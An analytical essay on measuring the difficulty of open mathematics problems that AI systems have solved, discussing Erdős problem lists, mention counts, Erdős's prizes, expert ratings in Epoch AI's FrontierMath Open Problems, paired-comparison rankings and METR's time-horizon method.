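Bloom has criticized the use of his own list as a benchmark for similar reasons. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the problems vary hugely in difficulty, importance and how much work people had put into them. Many of those that AI solved were obscure questions that mathematicians had forgotten until the website revived interest in them, and the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Bloom makes an exception for problems 90 (the unit distance conjecture), 146 and 183, which were famous in their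 fields and had been the subject of numerous papers and partial results. He calls the solution of these three by AI a watershed.

Part of Bloom's purpose was to clear away the more obscure problems. Quanta Magazine reports that he hoped modern techniques would do this and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". If that happens, the fact that a problem on this list is still open will slowly become better evidence that it is difficult. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the solved column within months, mostly through literature search.

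The list is also growing as people work through it. Sawhney and Sellke counted 685 open problems out of 1,105 at the end of October 2025. Almost a year later, Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* reported 645 open or unresolved problems out of 1,221. The number of problems with some other status had risen from 420 to 576, but the number still open had fallen by only 40. A solve rate on "the Erdős problems" therefore depends on when someone computes it and on how many neglected questions Bloom has recently added.

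### The hundred most-discussed problems

A ranking by attention should at least exclude little-known problems. djbinder ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them, then checked which ones had been resolved. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any year was four.

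The historical comparison depends on which hundred problems count in each year. A list of problems still open in mid-2026 leaves out any that were solved in 1994, so the earlier years need their own lists of what was open and widely discussed at the time. If the pool stayed at around 100, at most 31 solutions in 34 years means a hazard of no more than about 0.009 a year, close to the 0.01 that Hisano and Sornette obtained from Wikipedia's conjectures. Thirty-two solutions in half a year means a hazard of about 0.77 a year, more than 80 times the 34-year figure.

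The result rules out one reason to discount AI's recent record, namely that it consists of forgotten questions from the bottom of long lists. The 32 may still have been easier than the 68 that remain, because even among famous problems, the easier ones tend to be solved first.

djbinder also tested the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. This bears directly on how to interpret attention. If a conjecture is false, every attempt to prove it must fail, however able the people who try. A long history of failed proofs may then show only that everyone believed the conjecture, and finding the counterexample might be fairly easy for someone who looks. If most of AI's successes were of this kind, the fame of the solved problems would be a weak sign of their difficulty.

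Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the results that people obtained over the past decade. Leech and colleagues report 78 out of 372 (21%) for OpenAI's October release. According to Willems, 139 of the 576 resolved problems on Bloom's website (24%) ended in a disproof. None of these figures suggests that AI results are unusually likely to be disproofs. They cover only the type of result, so they don't show whether the proofs were hard to find.

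### What a mention is evidence of

A paper may mention a problem because its author made partial progress on it. But authors also cite a conjecture because their theorem assumes it, or because it is a good way to introduce the paper. The Riemann hypothesis has been mentioned for all of these reasons. A problem that is quick to understand will also be mentioned more often than one that takes ten pages of definitions, and a problem in a large field more often than one in a small field.

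Counting the papers that mention a problem can rank two problems in the opposite order from counting attempts to solve them. Suppose 300 papers mention one problem and 30 of them report an attempt to solve it, while 100 papers mention another and 60 of them report an attempt. The first problem has three times as many mentions, but the second has withstood twice as many published attempts. The number of papers can also be lowest for the problems on which people have been most stuck, because a problem on which nobody can make partial progress may produce almost no papers.

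Mentions also refer to a problem by name, and one name may cover several statements. The Jacobian conjecture is a famous question about which polynomial maps can be reversed by another polynomial map. Adamczewski and Bloom record that in July 2026 Alpöge presented a three-dimensional counterexample he had found using Claude Fable 5. But according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which is still wide open. Counting mentions therefore attributes decades of attention to the three-dimensional result, though people had directed much of it at a different case.

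The result also depends on when mentions are counted. A solution leads to papers that announce, check and extend it, all of which mention the problem. Suppose a problem has 95 mentions, five short of a place in the top 100. If AI solves it in August and ten papers discuss the solution by December, it enters the top 100 as a solved problem and pushes out an unsolved one. The share of solved problems in the top 100 rises, even though AI has solved nothing more since August.

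djbinder published in December, after the solutions. Papers carry dates, however, so anyone can repeat a count of this kind using only those that appeared before the burst began. For problems at the very top, a few months of extra papers probably make little difference to totals that built up over decades. Further down the ranking, where a handful of mentions separates many problems, the date matters much more.

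Other lists deal with dates more explicitly. Koucký and Rozhoň's *TCS500 benchmark* covers problems in theoretical computer science that were open on 1 January 2026. It keeps problems that have since been solved and gives the date of the earliest public solution that Koucký and Rozhoň found. It also replaces the yes-or-no label with a probability that a public solution exists. A problem below 10% is "likely open", and one above 90% likely has a solution. The probability can express doubt about whether a problem is still open, which Bloom's website can do only by changing the problem's status later.

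ProofAtlas's *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) keeps each problem's rank fixed within a dated edition. Language models compare problems two at a time and judge which is more important, and a statistical model combines the judgments into one order, with a range of uncertainty for each rank. This is easier to repeat than a poll of mathematicians, but the ranking is meant to measure only notability, using criteria such as centrality within a field, fame and practical impact. A short proof would not make a problem any less important on this scale.

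### Did AI do worse on famous problems?

If famous problems were harder for AI, a system should solve a smaller share of them than of other problems. OpenAI's October release allows a rough check. According to Leech and colleagues, the model apparently solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, including 90 from ProofAtlas's top 500. If OpenAI posed all 500, the model apparently solved 18% of them and about 8% of the rest (282 of 3,500). If OpenAI posed only some of the 500, the gap is wider.

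So the model seems to have done at least twice as well on the problems ranked most important. This comparison could be misleading, because the 372 include partial results and a famous conjecture has more special cases worth solving on their own. OpenAI may also have put more effort into the problems that people would notice. Still, the figures don't support the idea that the important problems were harder for this model.

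In the Lean trials, by contrast, systems did far better on the neglected integer-sequence conjectures than on the well-studied problems in FrontierMath Erdős (FME). But Bloom chose the FME problems partly because they seemed hard, and he chose them from those left after AI had solved many others, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of attention either.

Attention from specialists may both lower and raise an AI system's chances of solving a problem. An open problem that many specialists have considered is unlikely to have a short solution by their usual methods. But their work also produces partial results, equivalent formulations and surveys of failed approaches, and a model that has read these can build on them, while an obscure problem may come with only its statement. The stronger effect could well differ between fields and between AI systems, in which case no general rule would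 connect fame with difficulty for AI.

### Erdős's prizes

A prize is a different sort of evidence because someone has to choose the amount. Erdős often offered money for solutions, and Adamczewski and Bloom say the sums reflected his own view of a problem's "importance and/or difficulty". He died in 1996, so hindsight about AI could not have influenced the amounts he set. This is an advantage for measuring difficulty that mention counts and current opinion cannot fully match.

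The "and/or" makes prizes a weak measure of difficulty, because a large prize could mean that Erdős expected a problem to stay unsolved for decades or that he badly wanted to know the answer. His largest offer, $10,000, was for a result about large gaps between prime numbers, which mathematicians proved in 2014. Many problems for which he offered nothing have stayed open longer, and some of those may be easy questions that nobody has tried. A missing prize is even harder to interpret than a small one, because he posed thousands of questions and did not set prizes systematically.

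The amounts also don't form a consistent scale. A hundred dollars in 1960 bought roughly what a thousand buys now, so anyone comparing two prizes needs to know when Erdős offered them. Erdős alone made the ratings, and nobody can ask him to repeat them. Bloom's selection for FME gives some idea of how far a second expert would agree. It includes many problems with large prizes, but also many with none, and it leaves out some open problems for which Erdős had offered a lot. Prizes set by institutions can be even less informative. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven problems, so the amounts don't rank the seven by difficulty.

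It would be hard to tell how well Erdős judged difficulty by comparing the prizes on his solved and unsolved problems, because prizes also attract effort. Suppose a 500-dollar problem needs five times as much work as a 100-dollar one, and the larger prize draws five times as many people. Both problems would then have about the same chance of being solved in a given decade, so the comparison would suggest that the prizes were unrelated to difficulty, even though Erdős had judged it exactly. A fair test would compare problems he posed around the same time that received similar amounts of work.

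AI allows a version of that test that controls for effort. Someone could give one system every Erdős problem open on a certain date, with the same budget for each, and see whether the solve rate falls as the prize rises. This would show whether his prizes predict difficulty for that system, but not whether they predict difficulty for people.

### What failed attempts establish

Fame, mentions and prizes are all indirect signs of attempts, so it is worth asking how much the attempts themselves would tell us if we could count them. Suppose that every serious attempt on a problem has the same chance $p$ of success and that the attempts are independent. The chance that $n$ of them all fail is

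$$(1-p)^n$$

If a value of $p$ makes this chance smaller than 5%, it fits badly with a record of $n$ failures. The largest value that survives is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Failed independent attempts | Highest plausible chance of success per attempt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Failed attempts put an upper limit on the chance of success, and therefore a lower limit on a problem's difficulty. More failures raise that lower limit but never set an upper one. After 300 failures, the true chance of success might be 1%, one in a million, or zero. With no attempts, there is no lower limit either, and the problem could be anything from trivial to impossible. Much of the long tail of problems has had no attempts, so its difficulty is unknown.

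Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Specialists in the same field learn the same techniques and read the same papers. If 30 people try the same three methods, their failures may give little more evidence than three independent attempts, and the limit on $p$ goes back up from 9.5% to 63%. The failures show that those methods do not work easily, but they give much less information about a method that none of the 30 knew.

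The unit distance conjecture seems to be an example of this. Mathematicians had worked on it since 1946, and their failure to settle it was good evidence that it was very hard to solve with the usual tools of combinatorics. The model's counterexample used class field theory, which nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Within weeks, mathematicians improved substantially on the model's result. The eighty years of failure stopped being a guide to the problem's difficulty once people had a new method.

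Applying this reasoning to other problems requires the number of attempts and some idea of how much they differed, and mention counts provide neither. Epoch AI asks the mathematicians who contribute problems to its collection to estimate how many people have tried them. These estimates are closer to what is needed, but they depend on what the contributors know.

AI trials have started to produce records of failed attempts, which nobody kept for people. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project that ran a proof-searching system on all 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers had written in Lean by then. The system resolved nine, so each of the other 344 has at least one recorded failure by a known system. By the table above, one failure lowers the limit only from 100% to 95%. Thirty more failed runs of the same system on one of these problems would lower the limit much further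 for that system, but we would learn far less about how a different system or a person would do, because the runs would share the same training and many of the same tendencies.

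## How well do experts judge difficulty in advance?

Specialists often know things that counts of papers or prizes miss, such as who has tried a problem and where they got stuck. Expert elicitation uses this knowledge by asking specialists for structured estimates, such as how long a solution would take. Hindsight can't distort these estimates, because specialists give them before anyone has solved the problem. The estimates may still be bad, and the only way to find out is to compare them with one another and with what happens later.

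FrontierMath: Open Problems (FM:OP) is Epoch AI's collection of unsolved problems with verifiers. It began as a pilot of 14 problems, rated by the mathematicians who contributed them. Epoch AI expanded the collection to 50 problems in July 2026.

### What contributors estimated

Contributors estimated how many mathematicians knew the problem well, how many had seriously tried to solve it, how long a solution would take, and how likely a solution of the required form was to exist. They also rated how notable a solution would be, where it would appear, and whether it would lead to more mathematics.

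For the time estimate, they guessed how long the mathematician they thought most capable of solving the problem would need, working full time, to have a 50% chance of success. Answers ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, and the midpoint of the longest range is about 140 times that of the shortest. The number of mathematicians who had made a serious attempt ranged from 2–4 to 50–100.

According to Epoch AI, contributors generally stressed that their time guesses were quite possibly "no better than noise". Epoch AI believes that the wide range of answers still gives at least a bit of information, but the answers would have been just as spread out if every contributor had picked at random from a menu running from weeks to a decade. It would be better evidence if a second specialist, working separately, gave long times to the same problems as the first. Nobody can make that comparison with the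 published ratings, because they come from one source per problem.

Notability got a second look. An editorial board consisting of Bloom, Litt and Romik reviewed the submissions, and Epoch AI sorts the problems into four tiers:

| Tier | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | Someone posed the problem at least ten years ago, and at least two independent teams have worked on it. It is linked to wider questions, but no major research program treats it as urgent. |
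| Solid result | For a strong specialist, solving a problem like this would make a satisfying typical paper. Few people outside the subfield would pay attention. |
| Major advance | The median person in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note and probably make time to understand the outline of the solution. |
| Breakthrough | The median mathematician would want to know about it, whatever their field. It could be one of the year's best results in all of mathematics. |

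When several tiers seemed plausible for a problem, Epoch AI chose the most conservative one, since it would be disappointing to downgrade a problem after someone had solved it. Only the lowest tier's definition mentions age or previous attempts, while the other three describe who would care. Notability is easy to confuse with difficulty. Romik himself, in his commentary for Epoch AI, writes of problems with "the highest difficulty classification", although the tiers classify notability.

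Epoch AI also listed in advance some reasons to discount a future solution. A person might have supplied the main idea, the solution might rely mostly on an obscure earlier result, or a company might have used a month of supercomputer time on a search. The verifier might also accept something weaker than the contributor intended. Listing these reasons in advance guards against changing the standard after a problem is solved, at least for the objections that Epoch AI thought of.

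### The hypergraph problem

In March 2026, Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* announced that GPT-5.4 Pro had solved a problem contributed by Will Brian of the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. Brian had rated the problem before it was solved, so his ratings can be compared with the outcome.

A hypergraph is a set of points together with a collection of groups of those points. For any choice of groups, we can count the points that belong to exactly one of the chosen groups. Brian's problem concerns $H(n)$, the largest number of points a hypergraph can have if every point belongs to at least one group and this count never exceeds $n$. For $n = 2$, three points are possible with the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Choosing either group alone gives a count of two, and so does choosing both, because point 2 then belongs to two chosen groups. No hypergraph with four points works,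 so $H(2) = 3$.

The values quickly become hard to find. In a write-up for Epoch AI, Brian recounts that an undergraduate's program had to run overnight to establish that $H(7)$ is 17. All that mathematicians knew about $H(20)$ was that it lay between 64 and 71. For large $n$, Brian and his co-author Paul Larson had proved that $H(n)$ lies roughly between

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,n\log_2 n \quad\text{and}\quad n\ln n$$

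The upper expression is about 39% larger than the lower one. The FM:OP problem was to find a general construction that beats the lower bound by a constant factor. Brian calculated that even for $n = 15$, and with generous assumptions, an exhaustive search for one improved example would take about $10^{138}$ years.

Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* gives Brian's ratings. They are easier to interpret alongside the ratings for the M23 problem, which asks for a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular group of symmetries. Epoch AI's own staff contributed the M23 problem, and *Inverse Galois*, also from Epoch AI, gives the ratings made before it was solved.

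| | Hypergraph problem | M23 problem |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians highly familiar with it | about 10 | about 100 |
| Mathematicians who made a serious attempt | 5–10 | 5–10 |
| Time an expert would need | 1–3 months | 3–12 months |
| Notability | moderately interesting | major advance |
| Where a solution would appear | standard specialty journal | strong specialty journal |
| Would lead to more interesting mathematics | fairly likely | fairly likely |
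| Chance that it is solvable as stated | 95–99% | 95–99% |

The two problems have the same number of serious attempts, though ten times as many people knew the M23 problem well. The number of attempts is only a rough measure of effort. Work on the hypergraph problem included a master's thesis, an undergraduate project, and repeated efforts by Brian and Larson, and the rating doesn't show how long any of it took.

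The ratings for attempts and time are also hard to reconcile. Suppose the best-placed expert has a 50% chance of success after the estimated time, and that the hazard rate stays constant during the work. Attempts that together last $m$ times as long would then all fail with probability

$$2^{-m}$$

Five full-length attempts by such experts would all fail about 3% of the time, and ten would all fail about 0.1% of the time. So Brian's two ratings are consistent only if most attempts were much shorter than one to three months of full-time work, the people who tried were much less suited to the problem than the best-placed expert, or they all got stuck in the same place. Otherwise, the time estimate was too low. The same is true of the M23 problem, which has a longer time estimate but the same number of attempts.

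Brian's written comments were more informative than his time estimate. He reported a consensus that better bounds would need "some kind of conceptual breakthrough", but he suspected that the lower bound would be easier to improve, partly because its proof felt coarse and inefficient. He was right about the weak point. The model's solution improved the lower bound, and Brian said afterwards that its construction removed an inefficiency there. He added that he had wondered whether this approach might work but had found it hard to work out. Whether the construction counts as a conceptual breakthrough is debatable, and his remark suggests that at least part of the idea was already familiar to him.

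Epoch AI then ran six other models on the problem, four times each, using the same software. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each solved it twice, Claude Opus 4.6 solved it once, and GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 Thinking never solved it. A run counted as a solution if its construction passed the verifier. Epoch AI did not check whether these models could also prove that the construction always works.

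Four runs are too few to estimate any one model's solve rate precisely. Two successes out of four are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 93%, and no successes out of four are compatible with a rate of up to 53%, by the formula for failed attempts. Pooled together, the three models that succeeded solved the problem in 5 runs out of 12, and the other three in none out of 12. If all six were equally capable, there would be only about a 2% chance of all five successes falling to one particular group of three. Epoch AI had picked the three that failed to find the first model able to solve the problem, so this is fairly good evidence that the problem had recently become easier for AI. Brian's estimate of how long a human expert would need stayed at one to three months throughout.

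### Did the ratings predict what would fall?

Three more solved problems show how well the tiers predicted difficulty. One was to describe the absolute Galois group of the 2-adic numbers explicitly, by generators and relations. This group encodes information about all the finite extensions of that number system. Epoch AI's *A Presentation of the Absolute Galois Group of Q2* credits Claude Fable 5 with the first solution. David Roe, who contributed the problem, obtained the solution from the model in June 2026, and he and David Turturean later wrote it up.

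*The Mathieu group M23 is a Galois group over Q*, by Huang, Jackson and colleagues, solved the M23 problem in August by giving an explicit polynomial. Researchers had solved the same problem for the other 25 sporadic simple groups between 1984 and 1989. One author said it would be practically impossible to clearly separate the human reasoning from the AI reasoning, so Epoch AI at first marked the problem as solved by humans. In September it introduced a "human + AI" label for results in which AI was instrumental but did not work autonomously.

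Another problem concerned elections in which voters approve candidates for a committee. An election's core is the set of committees that no sufficiently large group of voters could jointly improve on, and FM:OP asked for an election whose core is empty. According to Epoch AI's *The Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, Becker, Greger and Peters proved that no such election exists, and they credit the main idea to GPT-6 Astra and a long interactive session.

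| Problem | Tier | Who solved it |
|---|---|---|
| Hypergraph problem | Moderately interesting | AI, March 2026 |
| 2-adic Galois group | Solid result | AI, June 2026 |
| M23 | Major advance | People working with AI, August 2026 |
| Core in committee elections | Major advance | People working with AI |

These four are only a partial count. In August, Epoch AI also provisionally credited AI with constructing a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 array of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions.

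The three dated problems in the table were solved in order of tier, lowest first. The two time estimates also match the order, since the hypergraph problem had a shorter estimate than the M23 problem and was solved earlier. This is very weak evidence. If the tiers were unrelated to the order of solution, three problems would still line up perfectly one time in six, and two time estimates would match the order half the time. It takes at least four problems in perfect order to bring the chance of a coincidence below 5%.

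The pattern also has other explanations. AI systems improved between March and August, and the people who worked on the M23 problem probably chose it partly because it was famous. The comparison should also include unsolved problems. Epoch AI's *Littlewood Polynomials with Large Normalized Mahler Measure* lists a problem in the lowest tier as unsolved, so the tiers are at best a loose guide to which problems are solved first.

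In a small collection, even a result that matched the ratings perfectly would be weak evidence that they are accurate. Suppose contributors rate five problems as easy and five as hard, and AI solves three, all of them rated easy. If AI had solved three of the ten at random, there would still be a one in twelve chance that all three were rated easy.

Changes to the collection make the comparison harder still. In March 2026, Epoch AI removed one problem that had an AI-generated solution because it concluded that no solution would be publishable in its own right. In July it removed the hypergraph problem because it decided "in hindsight" that the problem was not notable enough, regardless of what the AI's solution contained. That decision seems right by the published definition, because the lowest tier requires a problem to be at least ten years old and Brian and Larson wrote the paper in 2019.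 But anyone who counts solved problems from the current list will miss these two AI solutions, both near the bottom of the scale, and will therefore undercount AI's successes and overestimate their average notability.

Epoch AI's own trials could provide a much better test of whether models succeed less often on problems with longer time estimates. Its staff run each model four times on every problem with the same output limit, so the results include failures, and the solver and budget stay the same across problems. However, Epoch AI stopped displaying failed attempts on its website in June 2026 and does not report percentage scores for individual models, so readers cannot run this test using only the solutions charted there.

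### Forecasting the solver as well as the problem

Some experts have also predicted what AI would be able to prove. In the commentary that accompanied FM:OP's full launch in July 2026, Romik expected at least one "genuinely dramatic" AI result within a year. He also expected that, for at least that year, any breakthrough proofs would be fairly short and would mostly involve counterexamples and rare objects.

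His first prediction came true within three months, and his second proved wrong just as quickly. One paper in OpenAI's release of 6 October concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The important zeros lie in a vertical strip of the complex plane with real part between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis places all of them on the center line, at ½. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a narrowing sliver at each edge of the strip. OpenAI's model proved that no zeros have real part above 7/8 and, by symmetry, that none in the strip have real part below 1/8, which rules out a quarter of the strip.

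The proof is 199 pages long and establishes a statement about all the zeros, so it is neither short nor a counterexample. Leech and colleagues report that it also has a complete Lean version. The same release contains a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof relies on two other new results from the release, so the full argument is longer.

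The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, and djbinder credits it to Alpöge working with internal Claude models. Romik had used this problem to illustrate the limits of FM:OP. He wrote that a disproof would qualify, because a computer could check a zero off the critical line, but a proof would not. The November result involved a person, so it tests a forecast about AI less directly than the October proof does, but like that proof, it settles a general statement rather than producing a rare object.

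Romik's forecast about counterexamples was about proportions, so one long proof can't refute it. The October release as a whole is better evidence, since only about a fifth of its results were counterexamples. His prediction had a clear deadline, so it is possible to say that it failed. Litt expected a burst of solutions to "easy" problems and perhaps some harder ones over the next months and years, "and then a lull". He gave no date for the lull, so it is hard to say what would prove him wrong. Bloom predicted batches of solutions after new models appeared, with long quiet periods between them, and some results from people working with AI. The September label shows that he was right about the collaborations.

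Forecasting when AI will solve a problem requires judging both how hard the problem is and how fast AI will improve, so Romik's error does not show that he misjudged the difficulty of any problem. An expert could rank every open problem correctly by difficulty and still predict that AI will solve each one years later than it does.

Experts had misjudged how at least one pair of problems was related, though. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who called the zero-free strip a strong intermediate result that "no one ever imagined" seeing without a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. On that view, the strip was about as hard to prove as the hypothesis. A model proved the strip first anyway, although the full proof followed only about six weeks later.

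Roe's forecast about the 2-adic Galois group was narrower, and it held up. In Epoch AI's *The absolute Galois group of Q2*, he noted that the last major work on such descriptions dated from the 1980s, and he attributed the difficulty largely to the answer being "likely to be messy". He did not expect the problem to need major new concepts, and hoped this would make it a good target for AI. Both Roe and Brian were most accurate when explaining the obstacles to solving a problem they knew well, so it may be worth asking experts for more judgments of that kind. Two cases can't establish this pattern, especially since AI went on to solve both problems, which makes an explanation of why they might be solvable more likely to look right.

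### Comparing problems in pairs

A mathematician who has no idea whether a problem needs six months or six years may still be confident that it is harder than another. Paired comparison uses judgments of this kind. The Bradley–Terry model turns them into a scale by giving each problem $i$ a score $s_i$ and setting the chance that a rater judges $i$ harder than $j$ at

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

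This is the same formula as the Rasch model for exams, with a second problem in place of the person. A computer finds the scores that make the recorded judgments most likely.

Suppose raters judge problem A harder than B in 75% of comparisons, which is odds of three to one. The difference between their scores is then $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. If raters also judge B harder than C 75% of the time, A's score is about 2.2 above C's, and the model predicts odds of nine to one, so raters should judge A harder than C 90% of the time. If they compare A with C directly and judge A harder only 60% of the time, the three problems don't fit well on one scale, perhaps because raters mean different things by "hard".

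The 50 problems in FM:OP form 1,225 pairs. Raters don't need to compare every pair, but chains of comparisons must link every problem to every other. The links between fields are likely to be the weakest. Many people can compare two graph theory problems, but very few know both graph theory and knot theory well enough to compare a problem from each. The relative position of whole fields could therefore depend on a handful of judgments.

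The scale also has no natural unit. A difference of 1.1 between two problems means that raters judge the higher-scoring one harder three times out of four, not that it takes three times as much work. If every rater ranks the same problem hardest, its score grows without limit, as the Rasch difficulty does for a question that nobody has answered correctly.

ProofAtlas uses paired comparison at scale to rank open problems. Its edition of 6 October 2026 lists 500 problems from a pool of 1,273 candidates, which form more than 800,000 pairs. When it combines the language models' judgments, ProofAtlas gives full weight to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, 0.95 to the GLM models and 0.90 to DeepSeek's. It describes these weights as modeling choices, not measured probabilities of being correct.

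ProofAtlas estimates the uncertainty in each rank by refitting its ranking model 1,000 times on resampled comparisons. The resulting ranges show how far a rank might move if the same language models had judged a different sample of pairs, but they can't reveal a bias that the language models share. If all the language models favor problems that come up often in their training text, every fit will have that bias, and the ranges may still be narrow.

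The models compare problems by importance, and ProofAtlas states that its ranking is not a forecast of which problems will be solved next. The same method could rank problems by difficulty if the models were asked which of two problems is harder, but they might simply choose the more famous one. Mathematicians would have to compare a sample of the same pairs before anyone could trust the ranking.

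### More raters, and scores for them

The easiest way to improve a survey like Epoch AI's would be to ask several specialists about each problem without showing them one another's answers. Contributors rate problems from their own research, and the collection pays them, so it would help if some of the other raters had no stake in the problem.

Let $r$ be the correlation between two independent raters' estimates across many problems. If their errors are unrelated, $r$ is also the share of the variation in one rater's estimates that reflects real differences between the problems. For the average of $k$ raters, that share rises to

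$$\frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

| Correlation between two raters | Average of 3 raters | Average of 10 raters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

Averaging many poor estimates can produce a useful one, provided that the estimates contain some information. If time guesses are only noise, $r$ is zero and averaging a hundred of them doesn't help. Epoch AI's contributors compared their guesses to noise, and publishing $r$ would show whether they were right or too modest.

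However, experts can agree and still be wrong. Brian had discussed the hypergraph problem with several of the people who knew it best, and they shared the view that it needed a conceptual breakthrough. If that view was mistaken, adding them as raters would have increased agreement and repeated the mistake. The estimates also have to be scored against actual outcomes.

The easiest rating to score is the probability that a problem has a solution of the required form. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if a solution exists and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Brian's rating, taken as 97%, scores 0.0009. For the pilot, Epoch AI aimed for problems that contributors thought at least 80% likely to be solvable. A rating of 80% for the election problem would score 0.64,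 because no election of the required kind exists.

Scores like these can make optimists look more accurate than they are. A verifier can only confirm solutions, so estimates for problems that have a solution may be scored sooner than estimates for problems that don't. In September 2026, Epoch AI dropped a problem on Littlewood–Richardson coefficients because its staff were no longer confident that a counterexample small enough for the verifier existed. The removal suggests that a high probability was too optimistic, but an estimate for that problem would have no outcome to be scored against.

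Time estimates are the hardest to score, and AI has made this worse because when it solves a problem first, nobody observes how long the best-placed expert would have taken. A mathematician is unlikely to spend three months on Brian's problem just to check his estimate, and anyone who tried would have to avoid reading the published answer. Comparing the estimates with AI solve rates would test whether they predict difficulty for AI. To test whether they predict human time, researchers would have to collect estimates for problems that people later solve without AI, and those people would have to record their hours.

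## Can difficulty be measured in human working time?

FM:OP's contributors had to guess how long an expert would need, because nobody had solved their problems. When people can finish a task, researchers can time them instead. Working time is an attractive measure of difficulty because it uses the same unit across fields such as topology and graph theory, and researchers can record it before any AI system tries the task.

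### The METR time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses human time to measure the difficulty of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current version:

1. Skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, attempt each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the average.
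2. METR runs the AI model six times on each task.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the model's 50% time horizon.

If $t$ is the length of a task and $h$ is the horizon, the curve is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

where $b$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and $b = 1$, the model has an 80% chance on a 30-minute task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task.

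With $b = 1$, this is also the Rasch formula for exams, with $\ln h$ as the model's ability and $\ln t$ as the task's difficulty. Exam designers infer difficulty from right and wrong answers, but METR measures it separately by timing people. A task that no AI model can do therefore still has a finite difficulty on METR's scale, as long as some people can do it.

The horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, though it is easily mistaken for the time an AI system spends working. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

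Published horizons have grown from seconds to hours. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of the original study, gives two seconds for GPT-2, 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nearly two hours for o3. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon doubled every 197 days over the whole record and every 131 days from 2023 on.

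### Running out of long tasks

The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 has a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite contains far fewer very long tasks than short ones and that the newest models succeed at nearly everything in it. If a model almost never fails, researchers can't tell from the data at what task length its success rate would drop to half.

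METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the expanded suite nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it added a notice that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". The results had also become more sensitive to choices in the analysis. For example, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a statistical mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of older models less.

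Longer tasks are expensive to time. If METR wanted three people to complete each of 30 month-long tasks, it would have to pay for seven and a half years of skilled work, even if nobody failed. In practice it often relies on estimates, which for very long tasks means going back to asking experts for their best guess. Of the 31 tasks in the January 2026 suite that were longer than eight hours, METR had measured human times for only five. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR estimates that the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

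### Does human time predict what AI finds hard?

On average, AI models do worse on tasks that take people longer, and the horizon depends on this trend. But individual tasks that take people similar amounts of time can differ widely in difficulty for a model. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

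Human time is also an uneven scale of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but the relationship was nearly linear elsewhere. Raising an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

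Outside software, tasks that take humans the same time can be quite different in difficulty for AI. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The November update included tasks that depend on judgment, such as designing a new evaluation for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. So we can infer very little from a 12-hour horizon on software tasks about whether AI could prove a lemma in algebraic geometry that would take a specialist 12 hours.

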